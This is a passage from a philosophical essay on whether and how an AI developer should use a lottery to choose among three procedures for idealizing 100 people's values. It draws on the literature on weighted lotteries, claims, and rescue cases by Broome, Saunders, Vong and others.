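If the developer is merely picking, she may draw lots or just as well run the first procedure on her list. The case for a lottery is therefore much weaker than in Broome's theory, where the doctor would wrong Karl by giving Carla the kidney because her file was on top of the pile. On the no-claim view, the developer wrongs no one if she uses A simply because it was first on her list. She has reason to prefer the draw only if she suspects that A is first for a bad reason, or that she is choosing when she thinks she is picking.

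Picking an idealization procedure arbitrarily need not be frivolous, even though the decision is important, because the person making it may have no reason to favor one option over another. A captain who has to evacuate a ship by one of two equally safe routes should take one of them at once.

A better objection is that A, B and C aren't much like cans of soup. *Choosing, Picking, and Reason to Choose* (2025) is about "hard cases", in which there are reasons for each option, but comparing those reasons doesn't determine which to choose. One sign of a hard case is that a small improvement to one option doesn't settle the choice. If A and B were exactly tied, making A's electricity a dollar cheaper would make A the better choice. It would be absurd for a dollar to settle whether humanity should reflect alone or together, so A and B are probably not exactly tied.

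Ullmann-Margalit's later work on "big decisions" suggests one way the developer could reach such a point. Big decisions, such as whether to become a parent, may change a person's most deeply held values, so it is unclear whether she should decide by the values she has now or those she would have afterward. The developer faces a similar question on behalf of 100 people when choosing how to idealize their values.

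In a hard case the developer can still pick, but she would be setting aside reasons that matter, so she should first make sure that no remaining reason would settle the choice. When the evidence in a criminal trial is evenly balanced, the court acquits rather than tossing a coin or letting the judge pick, because convicting an innocent person is worse than freeing a guilty one. Similarly, if C's mistakes turned out to be easier to notice and undo, since people would have endorsed each small step, the developer could adopt a presumption in favor of C and would not need a lottery.

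### Two groups with something at stake

The second half of the dilemma is the argument that if the developer has no reason to prefer one procedure over another, nobody has a claim. An example from Saunders shows what is wrong with this inference.

Two groups will receive either (3, 2) or (2, 3), where the first number is what the first group gets. Either way, the total is 5 and the gap between the groups is 1. If nothing else distinguishes the groups, neither outcome is better overall, and someone who cared only about the overall good could pick either. But each group would get one unit less under the outcome that favors the other. Saunders argues that because each group has this stake, the choice must be fair to both.

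Suppose instead that both options gave the groups (3, 2) and differed only in which of two identical trucks delivered the goods. Anyone could then pick a truck arbitrarily. In Saunders's example, the options balance only because one group's gain offsets the other's loss, as when a doctor has one kidney for two patients. If people care about how A, B and C differ, the developer's choice may be like this too. Her indifference, or her inability to rank the procedures, doesn't show that the people affected have no grounds for complaint.

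The defender can reply that having a stake is not enough to have a claim. If Wu's donor had five lottery tickets for the two charities, she could give three to whichever she liked and two to the other. But if a father divided five treats between his two children three and two on a whim, the child who got fewer would have a legitimate complaint. The numbers are the same in both cases, so the difference must again come from how the person deciding is related to the people affected.

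### What would turn a stake into a claim

A person's stake becomes a claim only if the developer has a duty to that person. The duty might come from a promise. If she persuaded the 100 people to share their data by telling them that the AI would serve them all equally, she would owe them equal treatment, much as Romeo owes Abram and Benvolio their money. The duty might also arise because the people already own what the AI will distribute. If the AI will decide how to use land that belongs to all of them, a procedure that favors some of them gives those people more control over common property.

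The most plausible source of a claim is power. A government that has to choose between two equally good railway routes ought to be fair to the towns on both, because it governs both. If the AI set the terms on which everyone lived, its developer would be in a similar position, even if nobody had appointed her and she had promised nothing.

People wouldn't have a claim just because the AI affected them and they couldn't opt out. Carmakers put many blacksmiths out of business without giving them a say, but the blacksmiths had no claim that everyone else should keep riding horses. The carmakers changed what blacksmiths could sell without acquiring authority over how they lived. So whether people have a claim depends largely on what the AI would control and whether they could overrule it. The developer of an AI that only gave advice would be closer to the donor than to the government.

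Even a developer with duties to all 100 people might not owe them the part in dispute. If each of Saunders's groups has a claim to 2 units, both outcomes satisfy both claims in full, and the extra unit is a bonus. Likewise, A, B and C all lead to worlds that the 100 people could accept. Perhaps the developer owes them only an acceptable world, in which case she can pick any of the three.

This is probably the best defense of the no-claim view, but it doesn't work for every relationship. It works for a donor, who can do as she likes with the rest of her money once she has given two charities what she promised them. But a father who has given both his children a proper dinner still shouldn't give the only dessert to whichever child happens to be sitting on his left, because his duty to be fair to them covers treats as well as necessities. A government that has met everyone's basic needs also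 can't spend the rest of its budget however it likes, and a developer whose AI governed people would probably have a similar duty to be fair.

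## Whether the three views lead to different odds

The developer needs odds to hold a draw. Two of the three views about who has a claim lead to the same odds in the example with groups of 70, 20 and 10 people.

If procedures A, B and C have equal claims, each should have a 1/3 chance of winning. Suppose instead that the 100 people have equal claims to a result that favors their views. Each person should then have the same chance of getting such a result. A person whose views A favors gets one only if A wins, so her chance is the same as A's, and the same goes for B and C. Each procedure must therefore again have a 1/3 chance, whatever the sizes of the groups, even if they are 98, 1 and 1.

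Claims to influence lead to different odds. In lottery voting, each person has a 1/100 chance of casting the deciding vote. If everyone votes for the procedure that favors their own views, A has a 0.7 chance, B 0.2 and C 0.1. If all 100 endorsed C and voted for it instead, C would be certain to win.

If no one has a claim, the odds can't be proportional to claims, so fairness in Broome's sense doesn't determine them. The developer might give each procedure a 1/3 chance because that is simple, or give better odds to the procedures she has more confidence in, which is how the models of equal say treat moral theories.

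Someone who watched her hold a uniform draw therefore couldn't tell whether she meant to be fair to the procedures, to the people or to nobody. But her choice of odds would affect how many people could expect a result that favors their views.

| How the developer decides | Chances of A, B and C | Expected number of people whose views the result favors |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform draw | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | (70 + 20 + 10) / 3 ≈ 33 |
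| Lottery voting, if people vote for the procedure that favors them | 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.7 × 70 + 0.2 × 20 + 0.1 × 10 = 54 |
| Using A without a draw | 1, 0, 0 | 70 |

### One life or five

Philosophers debate the same three options in rescue cases, such as when a rescuer can save either one person or five others. Saunders (2009), in *A defence of weighted lotteries in life saving cases*, says the most common proposals are to save the greater number, to give both groups equal chances, and to hold a weighted lottery, which he defends. The debate goes back to John Taurek's "Should the Numbers Count?" (1977). Taurek would toss a coin out of equal concern for everyone, but Muñoz (2024), in *Each Counts for One*, points out that Taurek never claimed anyone must.

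Broome also thinks the coin toss is fair, and he considers it the only fair way to choose between the groups. He rejects the philosopher Frances Kamm's arguments for three other procedures, all of which she considered fair. *Broome on Fairness and Lotteries* (Lazenby 2014) explains how Broome's view follows from his theory. All six people have equally strong claims, and the coin gives the one person the same chance of being saved as each of the five.

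The coin toss saves (1 + 5) / 2 = 3 people on average. Broome would still save the five without a toss, because he thinks the greater good of saving them overrides fairness.

A uniform draw among A, B and C is like this coin toss, but with three groups instead of two. If we extend Broome's reasoning, the draw is fair to people with equal claims to a favorable result, but the developer might still be right to use A without a draw. She would then favor the views of 70 people, whereas a draw would favor the views of about 33 on average.

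This argument is weaker than the argument for saving the five. Everyone in the rescue case stands to lose the same thing, but a procedure can favor a person's views by a lot or a little. If the 70 would hardly notice the difference between A and C, while the other groups cared about it enormously, counting people would overstate how much good A does. And since people's present values may be mistaken, advancing them may not do good in the way that saving a life does.

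How easily the greater good outweighs fairness may also depend on what people have claims to. *Constrained Fairness in Distribution* (Hausman 2022) discusses an example from *Weighing Up Weighted Lotteries* (Vong 2020). In it, 1,000 people have equal claims to a good, which can go to the first 500, the last 500, or everyone except the first and the last person. All 1,000 have equal chances only if each group of 500 has a 1/2 chance and the group of 998 has none. If the good is a medicine that saves lives, Hausman would give it to the 998. If it is a seat at a presidential inauguration, treating people equally may matter more than seating nearly all of them. The choice among the three procedures is less like the medicine case in that all three lead to worlds the 100 people could accept. But people presumably care much more about what the AI does to the world than about a seat at a ceremony.

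The size of the largest group matters too. In *Against Always Benefiting the Greater Number* (Vong, 2016), a rescue team can reach only one of 20 islands before a typhoon kills everyone on the others. The islands have 100 inhabitants in total, and the largest group has eight. Saving those eight without a lottery leaves 92 people with no chance. If the largest group instead had 908 people, saving them without a lottery would also leave 92 people with no chance, but Vong finds this less unfair because the 92 would be a small minority.

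Choosing the eight directly would also save only three more people than a uniform draw among the 20 islands, which saves 100 / 20 = 5 on average. The developer's example is closer to the version with 908 people, since A favors a clear majority. If she had 20 procedures and the most widely favorable one suited eight people out of 100, using it without a draw would be much harder to justify.

### Equal chances or equal tickets

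Tank, Wendler and Carstensen-Mainka (2024), in *Absolute Fairness and Weighted Lotteries*, disagree that people with equal claims must have equal chances. They think each person should raise her group's chance of winning by the same amount. On this view, each of the 100 people adds 1/100 to the chance of the procedure that favors her views, which gives A 0.7, B 0.2 and C 0.1.

Lottery voting gives these odds, but the developer could also get them without a vote by writing all 100 names on tickets, drawing one, and using the procedure that favors that person's views. Jens Timmermann has proposed this kind of lottery for rescue cases. The two methods differ when a person endorses a procedure that doesn't favor her views. The woman who wants wild land, for example, endorses C although A favors her views, so drawing her name selects A and drawing her vote selects C.

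So odds of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 don't show that people have claims to influence, just as odds of 1/3 don't show that procedures have claims. They might come from a different idea of how to treat equal claims to a result equally.

A person whose views C favors could complain that the name draw gives her only a seventh of the chance it gives someone with an equally strong claim. The developer could answer that everyone had one ticket, and that the other person has a better chance only because more people share that person's views. I find this answer convincing if people are owed influence.

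It is less convincing if they are owed a favorable result, because under Broome's theory we then compare people's chances of getting that result, not how many tickets they hold.

The 70 also have a complaint about the uniform draw, since A's chance would be the same if it favored only one of them. Kamm and T. M. Scanlon both argue that each person's presence should make some difference, at least by breaking a tie. Muñoz replies that equality doesn't require this. If a rule changes nothing unless everyone agrees, each voter has the same veto. The rule is therefore anonymous, but one voter who changes sides may not break a tie. Muñoz concludes that treating people as equals doesn't settle whether numbers count. He is discussing whom to save, not what odds to use, but the point applies to odds too. In both the uniform draw and the name draw, two people could swap places without affecting the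 odds, so neither group can win the argument by appealing to equality alone.

*The Disrespectfulness of Weighted Survival Lotteries* (2020) opposes lotteries weighted by group size but presents them as a tempting compromise between saving the greatest number and giving equal chances. The figures fit that description, since the weighted lottery's 54 lies between the other two procedures' 33 and 70.

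### Splitting a procedure in two

Suppose the team behind A submits two versions, A1 and A2, which differ only in whether each person reflects for ten simulated years or eleven. If all procedures have equal claims, each of the four gets a 1/4 chance, so the chance of solitary reflection rises from 1/3 to 1/2, although nobody has found a new argument for it. If the team submitted 98 versions, solitary reflection would have a 98% chance.

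If people have claims to a favorable result, splitting A shouldn't matter. The 70 get what they want whichever version wins, so A1 and A2 should have a combined chance of 1/3, perhaps 1/6 each. But this works only if a result can count as favorable to someone even when it is very slightly worse for them than the best one. Taken strictly, the definition of favoring doesn't allow this. If A1 were slightly better for 40 of the 70 and A2 for the other 30, there would be four groups, and equal chances would again mean 1/4 for each procedure. To avoid this, the developer has to decide how large a difference she can ignore.

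Lottery voting doesn't require that decision. However the 70 divide their votes between A1 and A2, the two versions together have a 0.7 chance.

Voting theorists study a similar problem. Two candidates are perfect clones if every voter ranks them next to each other. A voting rule is independent of clones if removing a clone doesn't change the outcome. In *Independence of Approximate Clones*, Delemazure (2026) notes that perfect clones are unlikely in elections with many voters, and examines candidates who are nearly clones.

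This definition depends on how voters rank the candidates, not on how similar the candidates are. That suits the view that people have claims. Two procedures with entirely different designs could be clones if everyone ranked their results next to each other, while a small change in the code might produce a procedure that people ranked very differently. A defender of the procedures' claims can't easily use this definition, because people's rankings would then determine how many claimants there were. She would have to count procedures by their design, and it is hard to see why ten years and eleven years should count as two methods rather than one.

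### A procedure that favors nobody

Suppose a fourth procedure, D, is added to the original three. Everyone would do better under one of the others, so D favors nobody's views. If procedures have equal claims, D gets a 1/4 chance and each of the others drops from 1/3 to 1/4. In lottery voting, D has a chance only if someone endorses it.

If people have equal claims to a favorable result, equality alone doesn't rule D out. The developer could give A, B and C a 1/5 chance each and D a 2/5 chance, and everyone would have the same 1/5 chance of a favorable result. She could even choose D without a lottery, which would leave everyone with no chance. Like withholding the kidney from both patients, this would be perfectly fair in Broome's sense.

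The objection to it is that claims should also be satisfied, which Wintein and Heilmann would count as a matter of absolute fairness. In *Saving People and Flipping Coins*, Bradley attributes to Taurek a principle that combines the two concerns by giving each person the greatest chance that everyone else can have too. Here that chance is 1/3, which leaves no chance for D.

But a procedure that is nobody's favorite may be a good compromise. Suppose each person values the result of the procedure that favors her at 10, the results of the other two original procedures at 0, and the result of D at 6. A uniform draw among A, B and C is worth 10/3 to each person, while D is worth 6 to each for certain. Using D would treat everyone alike and be better for everyone than the draw.

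It would be perverse to exclude D in this case because it favors nobody. The 70 might still prefer lottery voting, which is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7 to them, but it is worth only 2 to the 20 and 1 to the 10. A developer who records only which procedure is best for each person would miss this, so before she holds a draw she also needs to know how much worse the other procedures are for each person.

### People whom two procedures favor equally

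The calculation that gave each procedure a 1/3 chance assumed that each person's views are favored by only one procedure. Suppose instead that ten of the 70 would do equally well under A and B, and worse under C. If we count both A and B as favoring them, then 60 people are favored only by A, 20 only by B, 10 only by C, and 10 by both A and B.

Let a, b and c be the chances of procedures A, B and C. The ten flexible people have a chance of a + b, which equals the chance of the 60 only if b = 0 and the chance of the 20 only if a = 0. If both are 0, the people who need C have the same chance as everyone else only if c = 0 too, and then the AI would use no procedure. Any lottery that selects a procedure must therefore give some people better chances than others.

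Vong calls such situations overlap cases, and argues that because of them, anyone who believes in fair lotteries must accept weighted ones. In one of his examples, a good can go to only one of four couples. One person belongs to two of the couples, another to the other two, and four more people to one couple each. Vong suggests giving each couple a 1/4 chance, so the two people in two couples each have a 1/2 chance and the other four each have a 1/4 chance.

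There are several ways to choose the odds for A, B and C.

| Rule | A | B | C | Chance for the ten flexible people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make the lowest chance as high as possible | 33% | 33% | 33% | 67% |
| Make the variance of people's chances as small as possible | 32% | 26% | 42% | 58% |
| Divide each person's 1/100 equally between the procedures that favor her | 65% | 25% | 10% | 90% |

Hausman suggests the first two rules as ways of being comparatively fair. In this example, the first seems better. The second makes C the most likely winner, although C favors the fewest people, and it lowers the chances of the 80 people who need A or B. It does this largely to reduce the advantage of the ten flexible people, who haven't taken anything from anyone. Under the first rule, the developer can keep the uniform draw, even though it no longer gives everyone an equal chance.

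Vong considers the third rule but prefers a more complicated one, which accounts for how people's memberships in different groups affect one another. Hausman objects that under both rules, options that could never win can change the odds. In a case with four people, he adds two groups, each contained in a larger group. Nobody has reason to benefit either one when they could benefit the whole larger group, and Vong's rule gives them no chance in the end. Yet adding them raises two people's chances from 2/3 to 11/16 and lowers another's from 1/3 to 5/16. Hausman finds this implausible because groups matter only as ways of getting the good to people. For the same reason, a procedure that favored some of the people A favors and nobody else shouldn't affect the odds of B and C.

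Overlap can also make the smallest group the most likely to win a lottery that gives everyone an equal ticket. Tank and colleagues describe six people and five groups. Four of the groups each contain a different three of the first four people, and the fifth contains the remaining two. The pair holds two of the six tickets, so it has a 1/3 chance. The other 2/3 is divided equally among the four groups of three, which gives each a 1/6 chance, half that of the pair. The result is less strange for individuals, since each of the first four people belongs to three groups and so has a 1/2 chance of being in the winning group.

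### Claims of unequal strength

Suppose the ten people whose views C favors have claims twice as strong as anyone else's, perhaps because, like the monk, they would lose their way of life under A or B. If chances should be proportional to the strength of people's claims, C should be twice as likely to win as either A or B. The odds are then 1/4 for A, 1/4 for B and 1/2 for C, and the expected number of people whose views the result favors falls to 70/4 + 20/4 + 10/2 = 27.5.

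Doubling these people's tickets in a name draw would have a much smaller effect. A would have 70 tickets, B 20 and C 20, so the odds would be about 64%, 18% and 18%. Lottery voting with one vote each would still give C 10%, although Saunders notes that it can also work with unequal votes. If the procedures themselves have the claims, what the ten people stand to lose doesn't affect the odds.

It isn't clear that Broome would recommend a lottery here. Piller supports one when the claims are in the ratio 51 to 49 and opposes it at 90 to 10, and two to one is between those. Lazenby thinks it is a mistake to weigh the fairness of a lottery against the fairness of its outcome in this way. He argues that fairness in outcome always comes first, so a lottery can make a difference only when the outcomes are equally fair.

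In *Broome's Theory of Fairness and the Problem of Quantifying the Strengths*, Kirkpatrick and Eastwood (2014) object that the right weights are almost impossible to calculate. They start from Hooker's example of a medicine that could save either one person's life or another's finger. If the second person would lose an arm instead of a finger, he should have a better chance of getting the medicine, but nobody seems able to calculate how much better. Since fairness can't require the impossible, they conclude that it doesn't require us to satisfy claims in proportion to their strength.

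Sharadin replies that this objection would count against any plausible theory of fairness, since dividing a sack of grain fairly between people with unequal claims also requires knowing how strong the claims are. We often need only the ratio between the claims. If two people will both die without the medicine, they should have equal chances, and we don't need a unit for measuring the value of a life.

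For cases where even the ratio is unknown, Sharadin distinguishes what fairness requires from what makes compliance possible. He compares the fairness requirement to Bayes's rule, which tells people how to revise their beliefs when they get new evidence. Following the rule exactly requires knowing precisely how confident they were beforehand, which people rarely know. This is a reason to approximate the rule rather than reject it.

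Piller says that measurement is sometimes easy, for example when one person has worked nine hours on a shared task and another has worked one. When a comparison is vague, he suggests using a range. For a choice between saving one person's arm and another's finger, he would give the person who might lose an arm a chance between about 75% and 98%. If we pick a number from this range at random, with every number equally likely, and then hold a lottery with those odds, the result is equivalent to a single lottery that gives that person an 86.5% chance. The extra draw doesn't avoid the need for a precise figure, because it is equivalent to using the middle of a range that someone had to choose.

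Sharadin's reply defends Broome's theory, but it doesn't give the developer her odds. She still has to compare the claim of someone who wants wild land with the claim of someone who wants a quiet monastery, which is probably harder than comparing an arm with a finger. C should have a 43% chance if the claims of the people whose views it favors are 1.5 times as strong as the others', and a 60% chance if they are three times as strong. People who wanted C to win would therefore have a reason to exaggerate what they stood to lose. The developer might do better to treat claims as equal unless the difference is obvious, and to make sure before the draw that every procedure protects the monasteries.

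## Whether a chance is enough for someone with a claim

Suppose the 100 people do have claims, the developer holds a uniform draw, and A wins. Each of the ten people whose views C favors had a 1/3 chance of a result closer to their views, and didn't get it. They may have no complaint, because the draw was fair. But their claims were to the result, not to a chance of it, and it isn't obvious that having had a chance gave them any part of what the developer owed them. Broome says that an equal chance is a kind of surrogate satisfaction of a claim, but philosophers disagree about whether surrogate satisfaction exists.

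### What a chance is worth

Saunders (2008), in *The Equality of Lotteries*, defended school lotteries after one in Brighton and Hove, England, caused a public outcry. He argued that an equal chance is a surrogate for an equal claim, and that a chance of a benefit is itself a benefit, since almost everyone would rather have a chance than none. He didn't think a chance was as good as a school place. He suspected that people disliked the lottery because they wanted the same education for every child.

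Henning, in *From Choice to Chance*, replies that something can be worth having under one arrangement without giving anyone a reason to want that arrangement. If several hungry people need the same can of food, and the person in charge hands out can openers before deciding who gets the can, everyone should want an opener, because nobody can eat the food without one. But it would be a mean joke to tell those left with only an opener that they, too, had received something.

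In another of Henning's cases, you are in danger, and a rescuer can save either you or one other person. She will either toss a coin or save the person whose name she wrote earlier on a piece of paper. If you think there is a 51% chance that the name is yours, you should hope that she uses the paper. But if the chance from a coin toss had value beyond the prospect of survival, it might be worth more to you than the extra 1% chance of survival. You would then have reason to hope for the coin toss, even though it made you more likely to die. Henning thinks this absurd result comes from counting the same thing twice.

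The chance also seems to be worth nothing once the draw is over. If the developer offered to cancel the result and draw again with only a 1/50 chance for C, the woman who had just lost would be better off accepting. She would lose nothing of value by giving up her original 1/3 chance.

The Equality by Lot blog post *strictly eating chances you cant eat chances oh yes you can* (2017) argues that people can get satisfaction from chances. It points out that people value open procedures and time to adapt, so a drawn-out lottery can satisfy them more than a quick one. The worst kind is one in which an official announces that a lottery has taken place and reads out the winners. A developer who drew lots in private and then announced that A had won would be running that kind of lottery. She could easily do better by announcing the date months ahead and holding the draw in public. But the pleasure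 of hoping for a result is a different benefit from the result itself, and some people would spend those months dreading the result.

### Equal treatment without an equal good

These objections don't refute Broome's theory as Piller reads it, because on that reading equal chances are a form of equal treatment and needn't be worth anything to the loser. This is a good defense of the lottery, but it leaves the loser's own claim unsatisfied.

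It also leaves open why equal treatment should require equal chances. Henning describes a rescuer who doesn't know two people's birthdays. She rolls a 365-sided die to choose a date and saves the person whose birthday comes next. If one person's birthday is a week before the other's, that person has about a 98% chance (358/365) of being saved. Yet the rescuer hasn't favored anyone, and Henning thinks she could just as well have picked one without a die. He concludes that fairness doesn't require a lottery.

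Wasserman (1996), in *Let them Eat Chances*, begins with the American draft lotteries of 1940 and 1970, which people challenged because officials seemed not to have mixed the lots thoroughly, though nobody suspected them of trying to help or harm any particular group. Wasserman believes a lottery is valuable because it expresses an equal commitment to each claimant, not because it distributes chances. Veldhuijzen (2022), in *The Fairness of Lotteries*, objects that on this view a badly mixed draft was fair as long as people believed it was. The developer's loaded die would then be fair too, although people with claims would presumably feel cheated when they learned it was loaded.

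Lazenby has another objection to the expressive view. Suppose Karl had a chance of getting a treatment yesterday but lost, and today the doctor can give a chance to either Karl or Carla. Karl's earlier chance seems relevant, which is hard to explain if a losing chance gives a person nothing.

In *Egalitarianism and the Separateness of Persons* (2012), Alex Voorhoeve and Marc Fleurbaey offer a more general reason to care about people's prospects. Imposing a loss on someone is easier to justify when she also gains from it than when the gain goes to someone else. They argue that a theory concerned only with unequal outcomes can't explain this difference, and that one way to explain it is to object to unequal prospects too.

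These arguments suggest that the developer would treat 30 people worse by running A outright than by holding a draw that A happened to win, even though their lives would go the same way in both cases. The arguments don't show that having had a chance makes up for losing.

### Outcomes before chances

Lazenby accepts that entering a claim in a lottery satisfies it in a way, but he puts fairness in outcome first. Veldhuijzen describes an example Lazenby takes from the philosopher Brian Barry. In a society with rigid castes, nurses take newborn babies from their parents and reassign them at random, so that every child has an equal chance of a privileged life. Lazenby judges that a society with slightly less inequality and no baby swapping would be fairer.

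Veldhuijzen replies that birth is already a kind of lottery, so swapping the babies adds very little fairness, and the reduction in inequality has only that small gain to outweigh. This reply is less useful for idealization procedures, because nobody has already randomized whom they favor. A draw among them would therefore add more fairness than swapping the babies does.

Suppose again that each person values the result that favors her at 10 and the other two at 0, so a uniform draw is worth 10/3 to her. This time, the compromise procedure is worth 6 to the 70 and 5 to the other 30. The 30 have no chance of doing as well as the 70, but they are only one unit behind, whereas the draw leaves some people with 10 and others with 0. By Lazenby's standard, the compromise is fairer than the draw, and it is also better for everyone in expectation.

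If the compromise were worth only 3 to the 70 and 2 to the others, everyone would have better prospects in the draw. The compromise would still be fairer by Lazenby's standard, but the developer might reasonably decide that the added fairness didn't justify worsening everyone's prospects. His view is more helpful as advice to try to reduce the difference between what the winners and the losers will get before thinking about odds.

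### What the developer could tell the losers

Spiekermann (2021), in *Good reasons for losers*, argues that a lottery needs fair probabilities, and that whoever runs it should also be able to tell the loser truthfully that she could easily have won. "Easily" means that little would have had to be different for her to win, not that winning was probable. The developer could therefore say this even to someone who had only a 10% chance.

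Spiekermann contrasts a coin toss with a lottery that reuses old random numbers. Two people in their fifties need the same good, and it goes to the one who had the lower number in a university admissions lottery decades ago. Everyone has forgotten the numbers, so as far as anyone knows, each person has an even chance. But with a lower number, the loser would have studied in another city, made different friends and become a rather different person, so it isn't very convincing to tell him, as he is now, that he could easily have won. Spiekermann thinks a coin toss shows more respect for the actual loser and doesn't leave him to discover that his hopes were always illusory.

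The philosopher Johann Frick sees no such difference. He argues that if you held a ticket in a genuinely random lottery and someone offered to swap it for a scratch card with the same odds plus a little cash, you would have no good reason to refuse, even though the card was already a winner or a loser. Spiekermann replies that it isn't necessarily irrational to care how an outcome comes about as well as what it is. Frick seems right about what the ticket is worth before the draw, but this doesn't settle what would be a good explanation afterward.

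Spiekermann's argument gives the developer a reason to hold a draw even if nobody can tell whom the procedures favor. If she used A because it was first on her list, A's design and people's existing values would already have determined who did badly, and those people could never have won under her rule. If she held a public draw, she could truthfully tell the people who did badly that another result had been possible until the draw.

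This explanation may become less convincing with time. On the day of the draw, the woman who loses is almost the same person she would have been if she had won. After 30 years in a world shaped by A, she may have little in common with the person she would have become under C. And someone born only because A won can't be told that she might have won under C, because she would not have existed.

Some people could also object to the shortlist. Henning points out that a sexist official will underestimate a woman's claim from the start, not just favor the man once he has found the two equally deserving. Similarly, a developer could exclude a procedure simply because she disliked it, then run a fair draw among the rest. It would be false to tell the people whose views the excluded procedure favored that they could easily have won, so she should also be able to explain how she chose the candidates.

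### Claims that outlast the draw

Suppose Karl loses the coin toss and a second kidney arrives the next day. The doctor shouldn't deny it to him on the grounds that he has already had his chance. Vong (2015), in *Fairness, Benefiting by Lottery and the Chancy Satisfaction of Moral Claims*, explains this by giving each claimant both a claim to a fair chance, which the toss satisfies, and a claim to the benefit itself, which losing a fair lottery doesn't cancel.

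Lazenby makes a similar point about debts, according to Veldhuijzen. A man may be right to spend his last money feeding his children instead of repaying a creditor, but he still owes her the money. If claims work like this, the developer still owes the losers something even after a fair draw.

The losers' remaining claims matter if the developer has to draw again. Le Blevennec (2023), in *Fairness and Chance in Diachronic Lotteries*, discusses a case of Vong's in which two sailors fall overboard and one wins a lottery for the only buoy, but two more fall in before the captain can throw it. Similarly, suppose the developer at first knows only about A and B, and B wins the draw. Before the AI acts, she learns about C and D. If the claims behind all four are equal, she could run the second draw in several ways.

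| Procedures in the second draw | Chances of A, B, C and D in it | Overall chances of A, B, C and D |
|---|---|---|
| B, C and D, with equal chances | 0, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/6, 1/6, 1/3, 1/3 |
| All four, with equal chances | 1/4 each | 1/4 each |
| B, C and D, with a double chance for B | 0, 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 | 1/4 each |

Vong thinks Broome's theory leads to the rule in the top row, which doubles the overall chances of people who arrive late. He would include all four, because the losers still have claims to the benefit. Broome objected that this ignores B's earlier win. A sailor could win lottery after lottery and then drown because he lost the last one. Broome suggested giving the previous winner better odds, and Le Blevennec defends a version of this.

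By including all four procedures, the developer recognizes that the people whose views A favors still have claims. But this makes it easier for a developer who disliked the first result to get rid of it by finding another candidate. Giving B a double chance reduces that temptation. With either rule, she would need a deadline for new procedures, or she might never finish drawing lots.

Vong also thinks that a winner has a claim to be saved, but not a claim to be saved by one particular buoy. If this is right, the developer can go on helping the losers after the draw. For example, if A wins and she then finds a variant that serves the 70 equally well and the other 30 better, she could switch to it. Le Blevennec believes that winners have a claim to the specific thing they won, but concedes that enforcing it would sometimes be absurd. In this example, the 70 could hardly insist on the original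 version of A.

### A draw that nobody can undo

A remaining claim is of little use if the developer can no longer do anything about it. An AI that acted on A might use up land, shape what children learn and create institutions that no later AI could dismantle. The developer could avoid some of this by dividing the future into terms, say three of equal length.

| Arrangement | Average number of terms under C | Chance that C never gets a term |
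|---|---|---|
| One draw for all three terms | 1 | 2/3 ≈ 67% |
| A new draw for each term | 1 | (2/3)³ = 8/27 ≈ 30% |
| One term each, with a draw for the order | 1 | 0 |

All three arrangements give C the same average share of the future, but only taking turns guarantees C a share. With turns, a lottery would decide only who went first.

Taking turns works only if each procedure leaves options open for the next. If C went first and turned nine-tenths of the land into farms, A couldn't bring back an ancient forest during its own term. A's term might also change people's values so much that nobody wanted C anymore. The AI would also have to give up power at the end of each term, even if it was acting on a result that favored keeping power.

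A lottery isn't wrong just because its result can't be undone. Losing the coin toss is irreversible for Karl, and the doctor should still toss the coin. But both patients will die if the doctor waits for a better solution, while the developer may be able to wait without a disaster. Because the developer can't undo the draw, she has a reason to look for alternatives first and to limit what the winning procedure can do in its early years.

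### Sharing

On Broome's theory, sharing a good is fairer than drawing lots for it, because sharing gives people equal satisfaction and not just equal chances. But some things are worth much less in pieces. Veldhuijzen cites the Roman soldiers at the crucifixion, who divided Jesus's clothes among themselves but cast lots for his tunic.

One way to share would be to average the procedures' results. For the fraction of land left wild, the average is (1/2 + 1/3 + 1/10) / 3 ≈ 31%. But the answers to many questions can't be averaged. If A would abolish a practice that C would protect, allowing it every third day might satisfy nobody. Henning makes a similar point about rescue, where a person who is only half saved isn't saved at all. The parts of a result may also depend on one another. Under A, half the land might be left wild only because people would also be persuaded to eat less meat. If the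 developer averaged the answers about land and food separately, there might not be enough farmland to feed everyone.

Blending the methods is different from blending their results. Having people reflect alone for six months and then together for six months would be a new procedure, and its result might resemble neither A's nor B's. That could be a good compromise, but the developer would have to check whether it served the different groups about equally well.

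She could instead give each procedure part of the resources, so that the AI acted on A's result in some places and on B's or C's in others. Even if everyone has an equal claim, the right size for each part depends on what people want. If people want land for their own use, each should get 1/100 of it, which would give the three groups 70%, 20% and 10%. If each group wants a forest that all its members can enjoy together, equal satisfaction may require three forests of similar size.

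Dividing the land works best when people's values concern their own part of the world. A monk can have silence in one valley while other people hold concerts in the next. Someone who wants factory farming to end everywhere can't get that from a share of the land, although the groups might reach a deal, as in the bargaining model. The groups would also need common rules about pollution, defense and moving between territories, and a mistake in those rules could be as permanent as a bad draw.

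Like the soldiers, the developer could divide what can be divided and draw lots only for the rest. The losers would then lose less than if she drew lots for everything.

### Running none of them

The developer could also run none of the procedures, which Broome would count as perfectly fair. Vong denies that giving everyone nothing is as fair as giving everyone the good, because he thinks fairness is partly about giving people what they have a claim to.

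Running none of the procedures would also leave people less equal than withholding the kidney would. Karl and Carla both die if neither gets the kidney, but people without the AI would go on living in the present world, which suits some much better than others. A person who likes things as they are would lose nothing, while someone with a disease that the AI could have cured might die. If another company then launched its own AI, running none of A, B and C would leave the choice to that company.

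How much people give up by running none of the procedures depends on how the present compares with the possible results. Suppose each person values the present world at 4, the result that favors them at 10 and the other two at 0. The draw is then worth about 3.3 to each person, so running none of the procedures is both fairer and better for everyone in expectation. If the other two results are worth 8 instead, the draw is worth (10 + 8 + 8) / 3 ≈ 8.7. Even the losers would gain 4 compared with the present, so it would be hard to justify refusing the draw to avoid a gap of 2 between winners and losers. Since A, B and C all lead to worlds the 100 people could accept, their situation may be closer to the second case.

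Waiting a year does much less harm than never running any of the procedures. It rules out no one's claim and gives the developer time to look for a compromise. But the delay is irreversible for anyone the AI would have saved who dies during that year, so she should wait only if she expects to find an improvement worth the delay.

If people do have claims, the draw is the best remaining option when those claims are roughly equal and the developer can't find a blend, a division or a system of turns that serves people better. The benefits of acting now must also be large enough to justify leaving some claims unsatisfied, perhaps permanently. The developer must also be able to defend each possible result to the people it suits least. For example, if A would destroy the monk's way of life, it isn't enough to tell him that C could easily have won.

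## Whether a lottery can be fair when no one has a claim

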